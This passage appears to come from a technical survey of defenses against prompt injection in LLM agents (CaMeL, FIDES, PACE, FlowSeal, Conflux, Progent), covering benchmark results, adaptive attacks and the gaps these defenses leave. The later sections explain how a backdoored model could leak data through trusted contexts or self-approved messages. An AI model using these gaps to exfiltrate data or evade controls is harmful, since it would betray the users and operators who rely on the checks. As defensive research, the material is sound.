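*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results for CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, which raises the cost of running it.

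Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, doesn't require a complete plan at the start. When a tool returns data that would make the context untrusted, the harness stores the data under a name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the name to another tool or have a second model, which again has no tools, summarise the contents. In the honest example, the model can send the landlord a reply without reading it.

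Some tasks depend on what an email says. If the user wants a calendar entry only when the landlord proposes a meeting, the second model can answer yes or no. The harness may accept this answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because k yes-or-no answers convey at most k bits, too few for a complex instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

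An undefended assistant using GPT-4o had 152 genuine successful injections, and FIDES had none. Adding the same checks to an ordinary assistant also stopped every injection, so FIDES's advantage was that it could do more work with the checks in place. The figures below are for runs without attacks.

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks completed, undefended | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
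|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite, including email | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES's task completion rate was 16 to 46 percentage points lower than the undefended assistant's. Some of these failures were by design, since several banking tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an injection works. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of stored items or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model at the time, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Better models should therefore recover some of the lost tasks, but not those that the rules forbid.

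### Later attempts to reduce the cost

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defense that reduces task completion much less. Before each tool call runs, the defense traces where the call's contents came from and compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's request. Across eight full benchmarks and three current models, an assistant using it completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended one. The AgentDojo results below give the success rate for whichever group of attacks worked best.

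| Model | Attack success: undefended | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36% | 8% | 74% | 57% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 28% | 5% | 76% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48% | 0.3% | 0% | 63% | 35% | 60% |

CaMeL did much worse here than its own developers had reported. On another benchmark, attacks on the Qwen model succeeded more often with FIDES than without it. PACE's developers ran these comparisons and may not have configured the rival systems as well as their own. If so, operators could have the same problem, because the protection depends on labels and rules that someone has to set up correctly for each product.

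PACE usually reduces task completion only slightly, but on a smaller set of tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The tested version can also allow a call that one of its two checks has blocked, so the paper's proofs do not fully cover that version.

FlowSeal defends against a different attacker, one who talks to the victim's assistant and gets it to disclose private records during what looks like ordinary joint work. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026), assistants with detailed privacy instructions leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items under one such attack. With FlowSeal, which labels the records and checks every outgoing call, they leaked 0.5%. Assistants using FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best instruction-based defence. Each run cost 1.7 cents more and took 37%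 longer with FlowSeal.

FlowSeal reduces the assistant's usefulness more when the owner has agreed to share records. It then disclosed them in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mostly because it asked for consent less often. FlowSeal also relies on a separate model to decide whether an outgoing message reveals a protected record. When Shim and colleagues replaced this model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. The researchers did not try to defend against prompt injection.

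*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a rule that uses an organisation's existing permissions, so nobody has to write new labels. The harness allows an action only when everyone whose text influenced it has permission for it. For example, if employees may create calendar entries but outsiders may not, an outsider's email cannot cause the assistant to create one. Reading another person's text can only reduce what the assistant is allowed to do, so the assistant may be able to finish more work by acting first and reading later. The paper does not measure task completion, so it gives no evidence that this happens. Its proof also excludes messages, so it does not guarantee that data cannot leave.

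### The June 2026 adaptive evaluation

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had tested these systems mainly on fixed attacks, just as they had tested the filters that later failed against adaptive attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty's team tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can revise them during the task, so the team aimed its attack at that model.

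Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Narisetty and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten attack template. Disguising the template for the rule-writing model may also have made it less persuasive to the assistant. In the office setting, which includes email, no attack worked even without a defence, so the test doesn't show whether Progent would protect a mailbox. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

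PACE's developers later ran their own small adaptive search. It achieved 21 of 30 forbidden goals against an undefended assistant and none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4% at 95% confidence. Nobody has yet attacked these systems as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters.

### What the rules do not stop

Labels must be correct when they are first assigned. The harness normally treats whatever the user enters as trusted, including text pasted from a hostile web page. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES also treats data with no label as trusted. Labels can also be too strict. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people other than an email's sender and recipients may be entitled to read it, and a label that leaves them out would make the harness refuse legitimate requests.

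A permitted recipient may be hostile. If the landlord is dishonest, or someone has broken into the landlord's account, the rules still let the assistant send that account anything the landlord may read. The label only specifies who should have the data, so it cannot control what they do with it.

The assistant can also reveal private facts through what it does or refuses to do. For example, a user might ask it to email the landlord for more time if the user's bank balance is below £500. The email doesn't state the balance, but the landlord may guess why it was sent. FIDES blocks direct copying of data but does not claim to block such inferences. To block them all, the harness would have to forbid almost every action that outsiders can see once the assistant has read something private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

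Tasks that need the open web are the hardest to fit into these rules. If an assistant reads a user's emails about a dispute with a landlord and then researches the dispute online, every search reveals part of it. The assistant can do the research before reading the emails, but then it cannot look up anything it learns only from them. The user has to accept an incomplete answer, approve particular searches, or do those searches themselves.

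These rules also don't keep false statements out of a summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem. In the landlord example above, someone who controlled the email's text could still change the deposit figure.

### Which controls contain a backdoored model

The user's own words can trigger a backdoor, so controls designed to detect an outsider's influence will miss it. Access controls and limits on where data may go can still work if the model cannot change them.

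| Control | Effect on a backdoored model |
|---|---|
| Least privilege and permission checks before retrieval | Limit what it can steal |
| Allow-lists and containers without a network | Block the theft unless the attacker can read a permitted destination |
| Human approval | Helps if the harness shows the real tool call and the user reads it |
| Reading only trusted senders | Little or none, because the trigger need not come from outside |
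| Labels for trusted and untrusted text | Little or none, for the same reason |
| Labels for permitted readers | Block direct sends to anyone else |

FIDES illustrates the difference between the two kinds of label. Its guarantees assume an honest model, so they do not cover a backdoored one. The check on permitted readers would still block a bank statement from being sent to a stranger, because the harness applies it whatever the model's reason for sending. But an operator who relaxed that check whenever the context was trusted would lose this protection, because a backdoored model may be acting on the attacker's wishes even in a trusted context, where an honest model would presumably be acting on the user's.

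Conflux treats the model as untrusted, but its rule has a similar gap. If the context contains only the user's words, the harness checks only the user's permissions, and the set X does not include the model's publisher. A backdoor in the model can then do anything the user is allowed to do.

If a system uses a model to write the rules or approve outgoing messages, that model needs to be different from the one it restricts, since a backdoored model might approve messages containing the data it was trained to leak. A backdoor in CaMeL's planning model would be particularly bad because that model writes the program the rest of the system follows, although the checks on each tool call would still apply.

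The letting agency could contain its downloaded model by letting the search tool contact only a fixed set of sites that the publisher cannot read. It could also restrict each conversation to one tenant's file, so that if a backdoor did send data out, it could expose only that tenant's details.
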